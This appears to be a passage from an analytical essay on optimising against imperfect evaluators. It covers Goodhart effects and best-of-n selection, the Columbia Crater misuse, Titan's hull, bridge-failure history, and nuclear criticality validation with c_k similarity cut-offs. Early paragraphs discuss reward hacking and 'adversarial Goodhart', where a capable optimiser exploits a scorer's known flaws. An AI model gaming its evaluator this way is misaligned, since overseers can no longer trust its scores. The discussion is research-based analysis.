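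Checking a larger number of typical outputs helps little. Suppose there are 100 different bad outputs, all equally rare, and each expert check corrects the judge only on the output examined. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem then implies that even after 71,000 checks, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least 72 per cent of the optimised outputs are bad. This model is pessimistic, because real corrections often carry over to similar cases. For a simulator, finding the cause of one buckled arm could correct the predictions for many others.

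A search can reach only the shapes it is able to represent. A program that can change only a bracket's thickness will never produce a lattice, however long it runs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proves that if one method can produce everything another can, its largest possible overestimate is at least as large as the other's. A weak search in a large space may never find that worst case, so the freedom to represent new shapes matters most when the search is also strong.

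A designer who knows that the simulator ignores buckling hardly needs to search for a way to exploit it, and can draw an overloaded thin strut at the first attempt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" for active manipulation of a score. The models in that study were too weak for such strategies, and the paper warns that its measured curves might not hold for models strong enough to use them. But a designer who wants a working bracket could use knowledge of the simulator's faults to avoid them.

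Knowledge of real physics can keep designs closer to the tested cases. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the designer also multiplies each probability by exp(−cx²/2), a penalty on extreme values that reflects a risk missing from the simulator. The new designs then have mean λ/(1 + c) and variance 1/(1 + c). With λ = 3 and c = 2, the mean is 1, the old 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 409, and only 0.03 per cent of designs lie beyond x = 3. This designer searches three times as hard as one with λ = 1 and no penalty, but stays slightly closer to the tests, as measured by the number of equivalent tests, and proposes far fewer arms that buckle.

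Better physics can also move designs away from the tested cases for good reasons. A designer who understands buckling might add ribs to a thin arm and produce a sound bracket unlike any the firm has tested. Physical knowledge therefore limits error more dependably than it limits distance from the tested cases. Fannjiang and Listgarten similarly argue that the problems of a shifted design distribution disappear to the extent that a model captures the true causes. They expect models based on biophysics to be about equally accurate across all proteins, even if learned models are more accurate near the training data. That seems too optimistic for physics-based simulators in general, given that the bracket simulator left out buckling.

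A designer also doesn't always use what it knows about a simulator's flaws. If it is instructed only to maximise the simulated score, it has no reason to penalise a flaw that raises the score. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether more capable designers move further from the tested cases. That depends on which abilities improve together and what the designer is trying to achieve.

### Where the error lies

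Moving further can make the real result better or worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as selection strengthens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as the true goal plus an error, and the outcome depends on how that error is distributed. If it is normally distributed, heavy optimisation does little harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring cases.

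Wahi's paper, from September 2026, includes a numerical illustration small enough to follow exactly. It has five possible outputs and two flawed scoring rules.

| Output | Share before optimisation | True value | Score under rule A | Score under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
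| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Rule A greatly overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while rule B overrates the most common one, a. Before optimisation, the average true value is 0.3085.

Wahi's flexible method can shift probability freely among the five outputs, and reweights them by exp(λ × score). Under rule A, the average true value rises to about 0.666 as c, which has a high true value, becomes more likely. It then falls to 0.398 at λ = 20, where d and e together make up 80 per cent of outputs. Picking the best of n eventually does even worse. Its true value peaks at about 0.680, then approaches 0.100 as e is picked more often.

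The restricted method can only shift probability toward a or toward e, in a fixed pattern and by a limited amount. Under rule A, it ends at a true value of 0.603, because the limit stops it from concentrating on d and e. Under rule B, it puts 92 per cent of its probability on the worthless output a, and the true value drops to 0.042. The flexible method at λ = 20 does slightly better under rule B, at about 0.095. The restriction helped only when it kept the method from reaching the error.

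Distance from the starting distribution predicted harm poorly here. The restricted method's divergence was 1.22 under rule A, where the method nearly doubled the true value, and only 0.44 under rule B, where it eliminated most of the true value.

Wahi chose these numbers to illustrate a possibility, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs. Ordinary validation would probably expose rule B, because half of all typical outputs have its fault. Rule A's faults are much easier to miss because they affect only 4 per cent of outputs. The errors that remain in a simulator after validation on typical designs are therefore more likely to resemble rule A's. Stronger and freer searches are the ones that find errors of this kind.

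## Accident investigations of tools used beyond their test data

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and struck the left wing. While the astronauts were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater and concluded that the shuttle could land safely. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The case is evidence about whether an evaluator can recognise when a prediction falls outside the validated domain. It provides little evidence about whether capable designers tend to leave that domain, because no designer or search program chose the unfamiliar conditions.

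### Crater and its limits

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the formula to 1966, when engineers wanted to predict the pits that micrometeoroids make in spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the insulating tiles on the shuttle's underside. It predicts how deep a piece of debris will go into a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρₚ^0.27 (V − V∗)^(2/3) / (Sₜ^(1/4) ρₜ^(1/6))

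Here p is the depth of penetration, and L, d and ρₚ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the tile, and V∗ is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating. Sₜ and ρₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical, so Crater is closer to a model learned from data than to a physics-based simulator, and no conservation law justifies using it on larger debris.

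Engineers compared Crater with ice-drop tests in 1978 and with foam tests in 1979 and 1999. They used projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres) and aimed them at single tiles. Nobody tested anything larger because engineers did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. The Board's best estimate of the volume of the foam that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres).

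The Board gives two sets of limits. The first covers the inputs to the equation:

| Input | Listed range | Columbia's foam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Inside |
| Length | None given | About 20 in | No check |
| Density | 1 to 3 lb/ft³ | 2.4 lb/ft³ | Inside |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 in | 6 in | Outside |
| Speed | Up to 810 ft/s | About 700 ft/s | Inside |

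The second describes the tests themselves:

| Property | Tests | Columbia's foam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 in³ | 1,200 in³ | Outside |
| Length | Up to 1 in | About 20 in | Outside |
| Size as a cylinder | Up to 3/8 in across, 3 in long | 6 in across, 20 in long | Outside |
| Size as a block | Up to 3 × 1 × 1 in | 6 × 10 × 20 in | Outside |
| Shape | Cylinder | Block | Different |
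| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and the denser LI-2200 | Partly outside |

The second table lists 3-inch cylinders and small blocks, which doesn't fully match the 1-inch length limit and cylindrical shape it also gives. All of its sizes are far smaller than Columbia's foam.

Three of the equation's inputs (length-to-diameter ratio, density and speed) are within the listed limits because they don't depend on size. A crumb of the same foam could have the same values. The list sets no limit for length, which the debris would have exceeded, so only the diameter shows that the debris was too big. Size matters because, at equal density and speed, a projectile's kinetic energy is proportional to its volume. Columbia's foam carried about 400 times the energy of the largest test piece.

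The listed ranges are also much wider than those tested. They include a cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long, which has a volume of about 126 cubic inches, or 42 times that of the largest cylinder tested.

An evaluator should therefore take the limits from the test conditions, and include quantities that control the outcome even if the formula doesn't use them directly. Energy is such a quantity for debris, as the ratio of load to buckling load was for the bracket. Some conditions aren't inputs at all. Crater has no term for whether the debris hits one tile or a group of tiles. It also can't represent a block, so the analysts entered a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long. The cylinder's volume is about 565 cubic inches, less than half that of the block.

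### A correction that no test supported

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who analysed the strike, discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests with small projectiles, so engineers regarded it as conservative. It also does not account for the strong, dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam.

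The second reason was at least a physical argument, though nobody had tested it against debris of this size. The first rested on the assumption that an error measured inside the validated domain would have the same sign far outside it. Nuclear practice sets formal limits on extending a measured bias in this way, whereas the shuttle engineers relied on judgement.

The team's own briefing slide gave grounds for doubt. It stated that the speed needed to break a tile's coating varies with the projectile's volume or mass, and that foam can do significant damage once it is through. A small piece may lose most of its energy breaking the coating. If a large piece gets through easily, tests with small pieces provide little information about the damage it will do to the soft material underneath.

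The engineers also knew they were extrapolating. The bottom of the slide described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database" and compared the foam's volume, 1,920 cubic inches by a higher estimate, with 3 cubic inches in the tests. But according to the slide's title, the test data indicated conservatism. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whom the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. Engineers and a photo-analysis group asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have replaced some of the guesswork, but managers did not pursue them.

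The foam broke through the front edge of the wing, so the accident did not test the team's judgement about the tiles. The front edge consists of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a brittle, heat-resistant composite. For these panels the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The team concluded that foam, being less dense than ice, would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees.

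Comparing densities was misleading. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but one of those ice test cylinders weighs only about 0.075 pounds. The Board estimated that Columbia's foam weighed 1.67 pounds, about 22 times as much.

The engineer who ran Crater had been trained to use it but had used it only twice before, and had reservations about using it for this strike. The Board thought that more experienced colleagues at another Boeing office might have cautioned against using it so far outside its limits. That judgement is hypothetical, but it suggests that expertise can help people notice a tool's limits.

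### Firing foam at a real wing

After the Columbia accident, investigators built a full-size section of the shuttle wing's front edge and fired foam at it with a gas gun. They used panels from other shuttles that had flown about as often as Columbia's. The foam block weighed 1.67 pounds and measured 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches. It hit panel 8, the most likely site of the damage, at 777 feet per second and made a hole of roughly 16 by 17 inches.

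An earlier shot at panel 6 produced only a 5.5-inch crack, which by itself would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the damage varies greatly with where the foam strikes and how it is oriented. The shot at panel 8 hit at 25.1 degrees, somewhat steeper than the 21 degrees in the team's scenario, so it did not test the team's exact claim. But it did show that foam could destroy a panel, which many people at NASA had doubted. The formula's prediction was closer to the truth than the engineers' correction of it, although one correct prediction doesn't make the formula valid for debris of this size.

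The investigators also had to make sure that the tests represented the flight. Melis, Pereira and colleagues explain in *Columbia Accident Investigation and Return-to-Flight Effort* that the foam hit Columbia at high altitude, where the air pressure was about 1 pound per square inch. They fired small foam cylinders at force sensors at that pressure and at ground-level pressure. The foam broke up differently, but the forces were virtually identical, so the investigators could run the full-scale tests at ground-level pressure.

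They also developed material models for a physics-based simulation of the impact, and the simulation's predictions correlated well with the shot at panel 8. Simulation codes of this kind already existed during the flight, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for damage assessment because of the time needed to compare their results with tests.

### A hull with unverified strength

In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Two official US investigations in 2025 criticised the engineering of its hull. Marine Technology News reports that the Coast Guard's list of failings includes inadequate structural analysis and too little understanding of how carbon fibre behaves in the deep sea. According to DW, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the finished hull contained multiple anomalies and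 was not strong or durable enough.

Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, but OceanGate built Titan's hull as a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) found that the company never checked the properties of the finished cylinder against the theoretical values used in its design. Engineers used Crater outside its small validated domain, whereas Titan's strength calculation had no validated domain for the hull as built.

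Early tests had given reasons to doubt the hull's calculated strength. A 2015 design document gave a calculated safety factor of 2.19 for a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, but noted that further tests had to confirm how much compression the material could take. The company wanted a depth rating of 6,000 metres but would accept 3,000. Even at the lower rating, a factor of 2.19 implies survival to about 6,600 metres. In four tests of one-third scale models, the two with carbon-fibre end domes failed at pressures equivalent to about 3,000 and 2,754 metres, and the two with metal end plates failed at 4,200 and 4,465 metres. The Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres, so the best result was less than 1.2 times the required depth, while the standard the company was using required at least 1.5 times.

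The first full-size hull had been damaged by 2019, and OceanGate built two more scale models. The NTSB's *Titan Material Analysis*, a hearing exhibit, reports that both models had wrinkles and internal separations between layers, and that they imploded or nearly did "at or below 2,800 m". The company then changed the manufacturing process and built the hull that eventually failed.

Titan's hull had been tested to a sufficient depth. The Canadian investigators found data from pressure tests to the equivalent of 4,250 metres, and the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) counts 13 successful dives to the Titanic wreck in 2021 and 2022. The final dive would therefore have passed a check based on depth alone. But the Canadian investigators concluded that damage had probably built up with each dive, and the company did not know how many dives the hull could survive.

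Sensors on the hull recorded a possible warning. In an undamaged material, strain should rise in proportion to depth. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada compared readings from one sensor on two dives to 3,840 metres. The average rate of increase over the whole dive was nearly identical for both, but in the first 300 metres strain rose 21 per cent faster than that average in August 2021 and 98 per cent faster in July 2022, four days after people on board had heard a loud bang. OceanGate analysed such data inconsistently and kept the hull in service. It also relied on an acoustic alarm, though nobody had shown that the alarm would give enough time to surface.

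The part of Titan furthest outside its approved range was the window, which its manufacturer had rated for a depth of 649 metres, about a sixth of the depth of the wreck. But the Coast Guard placed the probable failure in the hull near its front end or in a glued joint there, according to gCaptain. There is also no evidence that Titan's designers went beyond tested limits because they were especially capable. The company had ended its partnership with a university engineering laboratory after disputes about the design, and had dismissed its director of operations after he reported defects.

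### When engineers extend a successful bridge

Bridge collapses give more direct evidence on whether skilled designers move further from the tested cases. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, they found that in several famous collapses, engineers had built a type of bridge successfully for years and gradually extended the design until an effect that earlier designers could ignore became strong enough to destroy the bridge. Sibly and Walker called this "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

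An effect that is minor in a small structure can dominate in a larger one. If engineers double every dimension of a beam bridge, its weight increases eightfold and the stress from that weight doubles, while the stress from a fixed load, such as one vehicle in the middle, falls to a quarter. If a small bridge's own weight causes 10 per cent of its total stress, then in a bridge four times as large in every dimension and carrying the same load, it would cause about 88 per cent.

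| Collapse | Type of bridge | Effect that designers underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways twisting and buckling |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | Wind load |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Motion set off by wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with small shape errors and welding stresses |

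The Tacoma Narrows Bridge best fits the pattern of a tool used beyond its test data. Its deck was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that bridge's deck. The design followed the accepted practice of its day, which did not consider how wind could set such a deck moving, even though several earlier suspension bridges had given warning by swaying in the wind.

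Other accidents fit this pattern less well. Henry Petroski, an engineer who studied failures, wrote in American Scientist (2004) that none of the Tay Bridge's individual spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Its designer had assumed a wind force barely one-fifth of what it might have been on the night of the collapse, and the bridge was poorly built and maintained. The main span of the Quebec Bridge was to be only about 6 per cent longer than the record span of the Forth Bridge, so staying close to existing span lengths gave little assurance that a design was safe.

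The engineer Scheer, quoted in the Happy Pontist blog post *Failed Bridges* (2010), found hardly any structural failure that more detailed calculation could have prevented. In his view, the cause was often something engineers had never considered, as with the bracket that buckled.

Physical tests can also miss conditions that occur in use. Before a new footbridge opened in Paris in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations. It still swayed so much on its first day that the authorities closed it. Designers had neglected the small sideways push of each step, which matters when a bridge's natural sideways frequency is close to that of walkers. Once the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the motion worse. London's Millennium Bridge closed for the same reason a year later.

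Some of the failed bridges had eminent designers. Robert Stephenson supervised the Dee Bridge, and a historian whom Petroski quotes blamed its collapse on a "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the time. But clients tend to give record-breaking bridges to eminent engineers, so they would appear in a list of such failures even if they were no more daring than others. Sibly and Walker did not compare eminent designers with less skilled ones.

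They also pointed to lost knowledge rather than greater skill, arguing that over the years engineers forgot the basis of a design method and the limits within which it was valid. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, reviewed earlier suspension bridge collapses and added diagonal cables to restrain the deck. His successors considered these cables redundant and left them out. This history supports the idea that success with a structural form leads engineers to extend it, but Roebling's skill made him more cautious.

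The collapses in the table came roughly 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker offered this interval only as a point for discussion. According to the Geophysical Institute's summary, Petroski used it in 1993 to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables fixed directly to its towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000, but none did. Petroski later counted the London and Paris footbridges as the expected failures, although neither collapsed. After a bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 might still be in range, but he later excluded that collapse because undersized connecting plates had caused it. The 30-year pattern is weak evidence because it can be made to fit such different outcomes.

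Engineers kept making cable-stayed bridges longer, and often noticed problems in time to fix them. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, wind shook the cables from side to side by as much as 4 feet. Engineers fitted a damper to one cable, saw that it stayed still while the cables around it swayed, and then installed dampers on the rest.

A list of collapses leaves out the bridges that stood, so it cannot show how likely an extended design is to fail. Six collapses would mean a failure rate of one half if engineers had stretched 12 bridges beyond earlier practice, but one in 200 if they had stretched 1,200. The Columbia investigators could estimate a rate for one hazard because they also had records of safe flights. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* lists seven known cases of foam breaking off the same part of the tank in 72 missions with usable images, and one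 of the seven ended in disaster. The findings do not similarly count how often engineers used a tool outside its tests and turned out to be right.

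## Engineering rules for deciding which tests cover a new design

Nuclear engineers have written rules for deciding which tests cover a new design and how far beyond those tests they may extrapolate a measured error. The most developed rules are in criticality safety, the work of preventing accidental chain reactions when people store, process or transport uranium and plutonium.

In April 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published two guides to the subject, both written mainly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* covers how to measure a simulator's error and decide where that measurement applies. *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* describes a calculation that compares a new design with past experiments. The guides are advice, but the industry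 standards behind them require validation and are endorsed by the NRC.

### Showing that a chain reaction will die out

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each may split another nucleus, escape, or be absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it. Engineers describe this balance with k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is 1. Water often raises k because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily.

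An engineer who designs a shipping container for nuclear fuel must show that k stays below 1 even after a credible accident, such as flooding. Engineers usually do this with a physics-based simulator that follows neutrons one at a time. It uses tables of nuclear data to look up how likely a neutron of a given energy is to split, bounce off or be absorbed by each kind of nucleus.

Engineers validate the simulator against benchmark experiments, in which a laboratory assembled and carefully measured a system with a k of about 1. An international handbook describes these experiments, and LLNL, a US national laboratory, reported in 2025 that it had 5,458 entries. Engineers simulate the experiments that resemble the new design and calculate the bias, which is the average difference between calculated and measured k. A negative bias is dangerous because it makes a system look safer than it is.

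The highest k that the engineer may accept from the simulator is then

limit = 1 + β − σ − M₁ − M₂,

where β is the bias, σ its uncertainty, M₁ a general safety margin and M₂ an extra margin for anything the experiments did not cover. With an illustrative bias of −0.4 per cent, an uncertainty of 1 per cent, a general margin of 5 per cent and no extra margin, the limit is 0.936. (Errors in k are given here in per cent, so 0.4 per cent means 0.004.)

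Engineers normally replace a positive bias with zero, because the NRC has generally not let applicants take credit for a simulator that seems to err on the safe side. The engineers who assessed the foam strike on Columbia did take that kind of credit.

Everything in the formula depends on which experiments the engineer chose. Nuclear engineers call the range of systems that a set of validation experiments covers its area of applicability. They describe it by the fissile material and its enrichment (the share of uranium-235), the materials that slow or absorb neutrons, the geometry, and the typical energy of the neutrons that cause fission. Experiments surrounded by thick steel, for example, may not validate the program for a storage rack with thin steel panels between the fuel. Every new version of the program also needs its own validation.

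### How far a measured bias may stretch

The NRC repeats earlier advice to extrapolate by less than 10 per cent and to interpolate over ranges of less than 20 per cent, but warns engineers not to treat this as pure arithmetic. One reason is that a percentage depends on where the scale starts. Ten per cent above 20 °C is 22 °C, but if the same temperature is written as 293 K, 10 per cent above it is 322 K, or 49 °C. A small percentage increase can also cross a point where the physics changes. For example, a bracket loaded to 95 per cent of its buckling load will buckle if the load rises by 10 per cent.

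The limit on interpolation guards against what nuclear engineers call wide interpolation, in which a set of experiments is so broad that irrelevant tests dilute the bias. Engineers at a factory that handles highly enriched uranium both as metal and dissolved in water may want to validate the simulator once for both. But neutrons stay fast in the metal and slow down in the solution, so the two calculations use almost entirely different parts of the data tables. In the NRC's example, the bias was −0.38 per cent for solutions, +0.12 per cent for metals and −0.13 per cent for all the experiments together, so applying the pooled figure to a solution would miss about two thirds of the bias.

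The same example includes a solution made with heavy water, whose typical neutron energy lies between those of the ordinary solutions and the metals. A trend line through all the experiments predicted a bias of −0.22 per cent at that energy, but the actual bias was −1.25 per cent. The error of 1.03 percentage points is larger than the 1 per cent allowed for uncertainty in the illustration above, and it occurred within the tested range of energies. The NRC chose this case to show the danger, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors occur.

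### A similarity score for designs and experiments

For decades engineers chose experiments by judgement and by comparing materials, shapes and neutron energies. Since the late 1990s they have also been able to calculate a similarity coefficient, c_k, which is the correlation between the errors that uncertain nuclear data cause in the simulated results for the design and for an experiment.

Modern simulators track neutrons very accurately, so most of their bias comes from errors in the nuclear data. If a design and an experiment depend on the same uncertain data in the same way, the simulator should have nearly the same bias for both, even if they look different.

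The calculation needs two ingredients. One is the sensitivity of k to each reaction, meaning the percentage change in k when the probability of that reaction rises by 1 per cent. The other is the uncertainty of the data for each reaction. If the uncertainties are independent,

c_k = Σ aᵢbᵢuᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ²uᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²uᵢ²),

where aᵢ is the design's sensitivity to reaction i, bᵢ is the experiment's, and uᵢ is the uncertainty of the data. In practice the errors in different reactions and at different energies are related, so engineers replace the uᵢ² with a covariance matrix C, a table that records those relations. The formula becomes aCbᵀ / √(aCaᵀ × bCbᵀ).

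Take a design that depends on two reactions and an experiment that lacks the second material.

| | Reaction 1 | Reaction 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the data | 1% | 5% | |
| Sensitivity of the design | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Sensitivity of the experiment | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Resulting uncertainty in the design's k | 0.30% | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| Resulting uncertainty in the experiment's k | 0.30% | 0 | 0.30% |

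The combined figures are square roots of sums of squares. The shared part is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so c_k = 0.09 / (0.58 × 0.30), or about 0.51. The experiment matches the design perfectly on the reaction that affects k most, but a minor material with poorly known data lowers c_k.

A perfect measurement of this experiment would remove the uncertainty from reaction 1 and leave the 0.50 per cent from reaction 2, which is 86 per cent of the original uncertainty. In general, if the errors are normally distributed, one perfectly measured experiment leaves a fraction √(1 − c_k²) of the uncertainty that comes from nuclear data, which is 60 per cent at a c_k of 0.8 and 44 per cent at 0.9. Several experiments that test different materials can together leave less.

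Seo, Abdel-Khalik and Epiney (2021), in *ACCRUE*, point out that c_k does not account for measurement error. A precise experiment with a lower score can therefore be more useful than an imprecise one with a higher score. The score also does not reflect what earlier experiments have established, so a second, nearly identical experiment gets the same score as the first even though it adds little.

### Where 0.8 and 0.9 came from

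ORNL has traditionally considered an experiment similar to the design if its c_k is above 0.9, and marginally similar if its c_k is between 0.8 and 0.9. NRC staff were stricter in 2006, when they reserved "a very high degree of similarity" for values of 0.95 and above. According to the NRC's 2025 guide to sensitivity methods, this was because the staff had little experience with the software at the time, and a cut-off of 0.8 or higher is probably reasonable. Its companion guide leaves the cut-off to be chosen for each application.

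The cut-offs go back to studies around 2000 by ORNL researchers, who used a statistical method to predict the bias from different sets of experiments. The predictions began to behave differently when the sets included experiments below a score of between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the system. *Investigation of Correlation Methods for use in Criticality Safety* describes 0.9 as a general heuristic drawn from studies of systems with slow neutrons, and notes that the best value depends on the system and the available experiments. Engineers have since applied the 0.9 cut-off to fast-neutron systems.

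ORNL has begun to re-examine the cut-offs. *Assessing the Impact of Sensitivity/Uncertainty Selection Criteria on Computational Bias Prediction* (Fassino and Marshall, 2024) examines how the choice of cut-off affects the predicted bias. *Reassessing the Origins and Contemporary Relevance of ck Acceptability Parameters* (Karriem, Greene and Bowen, 2025) revisits the original ideas and acknowledges that engineers may not fully understand how effective these methods are in practice. According to the NRC, recent studies using ordinary validation methods had not yet produced a cut-off that works for every system.

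Measurements do support one assumption behind the score. If data errors cause most of the bias and the stated uncertainties are realistic, the bias should usually be smaller than the uncertainty calculated from the data. The NRC guide compares the two for 413 experiments in eight categories. In every category, the average bias was at most about 55 per cent of the calculated uncertainty. But a few major materials, such as uranium, dominate these totals, so the comparison hardly tests the uncertainties for rarer materials, and using those materials may be what makes a design new.

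### When the score changes and the design does not

In the worked example, suppose physicists measure reaction 2 again and reduce its uncertainty from 5 to 1 per cent. The c_k rises from 0.51 to 0.95, although the design and the experiment haven't changed. It would rise just as much if they instead raised the uncertainty of reaction 1 from 1 to 5 per cent, since only the ratio of the two uncertainties matters.

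Spent reactor fuel contains both uranium and plutonium, so engineers have looked to experiments on mixed-oxide fuel, which also contains both. In early assessments, only some of these experiments scored above 0.8 for a spent-fuel system. After an update to the uncertainty data, only a French series built to imitate spent fuel did. A later update brought some of the others back above 0.8.

The NRC gives a larger example, in which a shipping package for fresh reactor fuel was compared with 2,104 experiments. For an infinite array of these packages, 128 experiments met the 0.8 threshold with one release of the US nuclear data and 1,298 with the next. The sensitivities barely changed. The count rose mainly because the newer data have a higher stated uncertainty for the number of neutrons that uranium-235 releases per fission, an uncertainty that the package and most of the experiments share.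 According to a note distributed with the newer data, their uncertainties lead to overestimates.

The similarity calculation can also understate the importance of strong neutron absorbers, which designers add to keep k down. A thick boron panel already absorbs nearly every slow neutron that reaches it, so making it 1 per cent stronger barely changes k, and its sensitivity is close to zero. But removing the panel might raise k far above the limit. The calculation can therefore rate an experiment without boron as similar to a design whose safety depends on boron. The NRC notes that engineers may have to validate such absorbers even when the similarity calculation indicates no need to.

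The comparison can also fail to account for a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. The NRC examined a drum of fuel pebbles in which graphite is one of the two main moderators. It found 131 experiments with a c_k of at least 0.8, none of which contained a significant amount of carbon. The stated uncertainty for graphite is so small that it hardly affects the score. The proposed extra margin for the missing graphite was only 0.055 per cent, but the NRC suggests further study before engineers rely on this method for a main moderator. The drum's uranium was also enriched to 20 per cent, about 18 per cent beyond the passing experiments' maximum of 17, so the drum fails the simple 10 per cent rule even though it passes the similarity test.

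The score also can't detect physics that the simulator leaves out. In the bracket simulator, which ignores buckling, a 1 per cent change in load changes the stress by 1 per cent in every arm, and the other sensitivities are also the same in every arm. If the inputs of two arms are equally uncertain, a coefficient like c_k between them is exactly 1, even if one arm buckles and the other does not. Nuclear engineers can use the score because decades of testing have given them good reason to trust the equations and to look for errors in the data. Few other fields have simulators that well tested. A predictor learned entirely from data usually has no table of physical constants with stated uncertainties to put into the formula, so chemists tend to use rules based on distance from the training molecules.

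### What engineers do about a gap

If the existing experiments don't cover a material in the design, adding only a few that contain it to a large set doesn't solve the problem, because averaging dilutes their bias. If 100 experiments have no bias and three with the new material have a bias of −1 per cent, the average is −0.03 per cent. The NRC advises engineers to look instead for a series in which only some experiments contain the material, and check whether the bias differs between the two groups. The series need not resemble the design in other ways.

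If an absorber lacks validation, the engineer can sometimes leave it out of the model. This raises the calculated k, and if k is still below the limit, the design no longer depends on the absorber's data.

Otherwise, the engineer adds a margin. For a heavily loaded boron panel, the NRC suggests changing the amount of boron by 10 per cent and adding the resulting change in k as a penalty. The boron data are uncertain by no more than 2 per cent, so this allows for an error five times as large. The NRC calls the factor of five "purely arbitrary" and chose it because it is easy to defend. Engineers can also calculate a margin from the stated data uncertainties, but these may differ between releases. For chlorine, two releases gave margins that differed by about 0.01 per cent in one application and by more than 0.2 per cent in another.

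### A reactor with few comparable experiments

The Transformational Challenge Reactor was a US government project to show that engineers could develop a small reactor faster and at lower cost than in the past. *Neutronic Benchmarking of Small Gas-Cooled Systems* (Hiscox, Betzler and colleagues, 2021) compared four preliminary core designs with 2,500 benchmark experiments. Two designs used fuel in coated particles and two used solid uranium dioxide.

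Three of the designs each had between 36 and 48 experiments with a c_k above 0.8. The fourth, a particle-fuel core with slow neutrons, had none. Hiscox and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.7 for that design, which gave them 36 experiments. They called the comparison suboptimal.

They then estimated the simulator's error for each design in two ways. First, they drew a line through the experiments' errors plotted against c_k and extended it to a perfect score of 1. Second, they plotted the same errors against neutron energy and read off the value at the design's energy. They repeated both after removing a cluster of experiments with suspiciously large errors. A positive estimate means the simulator's k is too high.

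| Core design | Experiments used | Error from c_k trend | After removal | Error from energy trend | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Particles, intermediate-speed neutrons | 48 | +1.41% | −0.57% | −0.53% | −0.86% |
| 2. Particles, slow neutrons | 36 (c_k 0.7 to 0.8) | +3.61% | −1.12% | +0.74% | −0.31% |
| 3. Solid fuel, fast neutrons | 45 | +2.52% | +1.42% | −0.10% | −0.66% |
| 4. Solid fuel, intermediate-speed neutrons | 36 | +3.06% | +2.13% | about 0 | −0.94% |

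The estimates for a single design differ by up to 4.7 percentage points, whereas Hiscox and colleagues give a normal error for such simulations as less than 1 per cent. For every design, some estimates indicate that the simulator's k is too high and others that it is too low. An error in either direction matters because a reactor has to reach a k of 1 to run and must also be able to shut down. The designs had not been built, so no measurement could show which estimate was closest.

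The c_k calculation identified the second design as poorly covered before anyone built it, which is what an evaluator needs. But the other three designs passed the usual cut-off with dozens of experiments and still got contradictory estimates, so a good score for each experiment does not guarantee that the set as a whole determines the bias.

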